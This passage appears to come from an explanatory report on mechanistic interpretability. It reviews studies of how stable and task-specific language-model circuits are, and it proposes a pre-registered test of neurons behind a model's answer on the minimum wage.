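Interventions can show which circuit matches the model. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units fits. High faithfulness alone therefore can't show that a set of neurons is the model's only route to its answer on the minimum wage. In a large model, it is also hard to know in advance which interventions would distinguish the routes.

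In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how stable circuits are by measuring how much each connection's effect in GPT-2 small varies across many prompts for the same task. When they calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With attribution patching, which estimates these effects, it often exceeded the mean. Part of the instability is therefore real variation in how the model handles different prompts, and the estimation adds further variation.

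They then repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples for calling a circuit stable.

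These figures may exaggerate the instability of good circuits, because many of the circuits in the study were poor. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for two of the three tasks disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Many circuits were also very small, so a difference of only a few connections lowers the Jaccard index considerably. Two circuits with seven connections each, five of them shared, have an index of 0.56.

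The third task gives better evidence that different circuits can fit equally well. The model had to continue a sentence with a later year, and the researchers changed only the search settings. One search found a circuit with 10 connections and another found one with 28. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts.

### Circuits that damage other tasks

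Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and is specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the top 10% of components by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of the components on at least half of these lists. They then ablated this circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

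| | Heads and whole MLP layers | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit (median) | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 27–29 points |

The ranges cover two attribution methods, RelP and a version of integrated gradients. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers recurred reliably, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 17 components were in all six circuits under integrated gradients, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

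For most tasks, ablating these circuits had done more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers. A researcher who ran only that test could have concluded that each circuit was the mechanism of its task, when it was largely a set of layers that most tasks need.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred. The 4–5% share is still far above chance, since almost no neurons would appear in half of the examples if each list were a random 10%. But a list of "minimum wage neurons" compiled from many prompts might include only a small part of what matters on any one of them. A specific circuit also isn't guaranteed to affect performance. Ablating the neuron circuit for naming the right person left accuracy on that task unchanged.

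In one comparison, the circuits depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits of heads and MLP layers found with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits found for the same task with integrated gradients and with RelP had an index of only 0.23. Finding the same circuit with two methods would therefore be much stronger evidence than finding it twice with the same method.

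### Components that carry social bias

Research on social bias suggests how stable the components behind a political answer might be. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) looked for connections behind national and gender stereotypes in GPT-2 and Llama-2. The most important connections for the prompts "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" hardly overlapped, although the added phrase barely changes the meaning. Those for two sentence patterns about gender and professions overlapped much more.

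Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the stereotypes, also changed which connections were important. Prama and colleagues later repeated this test on us-versus-them bias, with prompts that included political identities, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". In Llama-3 8B, about half of the 300 most important connections were the same after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, compared with about 0.05% expected by chance. Much of the circuit survived, but a list of important connections from one version of a model can't be relied on for the next.

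Both studies tested whether the connections were specific to bias by corrupting them and measuring the effect on other abilities. Chandna and colleagues' results varied widely. For "Afghan people are so" in GPT-2 Small, the bias fell by 36% and performance at judging grammar fell by 23%. For the "As expected" version in Llama-2, the bias fell by 35% with almost no loss in grammar performance.

Prama and colleagues added random connections as a control. These are their results for Llama-3 8B when they patched 1% of the connections:

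| Reduction in | Highest-scoring connections | Random connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 36% | 10% |
| Judging grammar | 21% | 19% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 54% | 50% |

They conclude that the connections behind the bias are entangled with general language ability. But in the control, patching more than 5,000 random connections was nearly as harmful, which suggests that most of the damage came from patching so many connections. Patching the top-ranked connections did affect the bias much more than patching random ones, but an intervention that damages the model this badly can't show how specific those connections are to the bias.

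### A test for the minimum-wage question

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits built into a model by hand fully met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

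A test for the minimum-wage question has to start from a specific claim, such as "these 200 neurons carry the difference between raising and lowering the minimum wage to the model's answer". The researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Write 60 wordings of the raise/lower pair. Use 40 to choose the neurons and set 20 aside, including some with new grammar and some that replace "raise" and "lower" with "increase" and "reduce".
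2. Choose the 200 neurons with RelP, using only the 40 wordings.
3. Repeat the choice on 100 bootstrap samples of the 40 wordings and report the average overlap.
4. Write down the predicted result of every remaining test, and what would count as failure, before intervening on any neuron.
5. Run the tests once, and report all of them.

Zhang and colleagues likewise specified their evaluation in advance when they tested their learned corrections on new prompts.

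Suppose the full model's average score on the 20 new wordings is +2.4 for "raise" and −1.6 for "lower". The written predictions might look like this:

| Test | Prediction | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch the 200 neurons from "lower" into "raise" on the new wordings | Yes minus No falls by at least 2.0, to +0.4 or below | It falls by less than 2.0 |
| Do the same with 99 random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer | The chosen set has a larger effect than at least 95 of them | Five or more random sets do at least as well |
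| Repeat the whole procedure on 20 untrained copies of the model | The chosen set closes a larger share of the raise/lower gap than the set from any copy | At least one copy does as well |
| Ablate the 200 neurons on verb agreement and on factual yes/no questions | Accuracy falls no more than it does with the random sets | Accuracy falls clearly more |

Most neurons hardly change between "raise" and "lower", so patching a random set may do almost nothing, and the chosen set would too easily have a larger effect. A stricter control draws random neurons from the same layers whose combined change to the residual stream is about as large as the chosen set's. This tests whether the size of the disturbance alone might produce the predicted change, as the experiments with irrelevant concepts suggest it could.

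The untrained copies may give almost identical answers to "raise" and "lower", which makes a change measured as a share of the gap between them unstable. Averaging over all the wordings before dividing helps, and the researcher should also report the raw changes. The researcher also has to select a new set of 200 neurons for each copy, because reusing the trained model's set would skip the selection step, which is the most likely to produce a false discovery.

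The factual questions should use the same "Answer Yes or No" instruction, to catch neurons that only format the answer. Another useful check is to ablate the neurons for verb agreement and measure the effect on the minimum-wage answer. If that changes the answer as much as ablating the 200 chosen neurons does, the chosen set isn't specific to the policy question, even if ablating it leaves grammar intact.

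A failure on one test can help explain the neurons' effect. If the neurons work on new wordings with "raise" but not on those with "increase", they probably respond to the word "raise". If they have a larger effect than ordinary random sets, but not than random sets that change the residual stream by the same amount, the effect may come from the size of the disturbance rather than from anything the neurons represent about the minimum wage.
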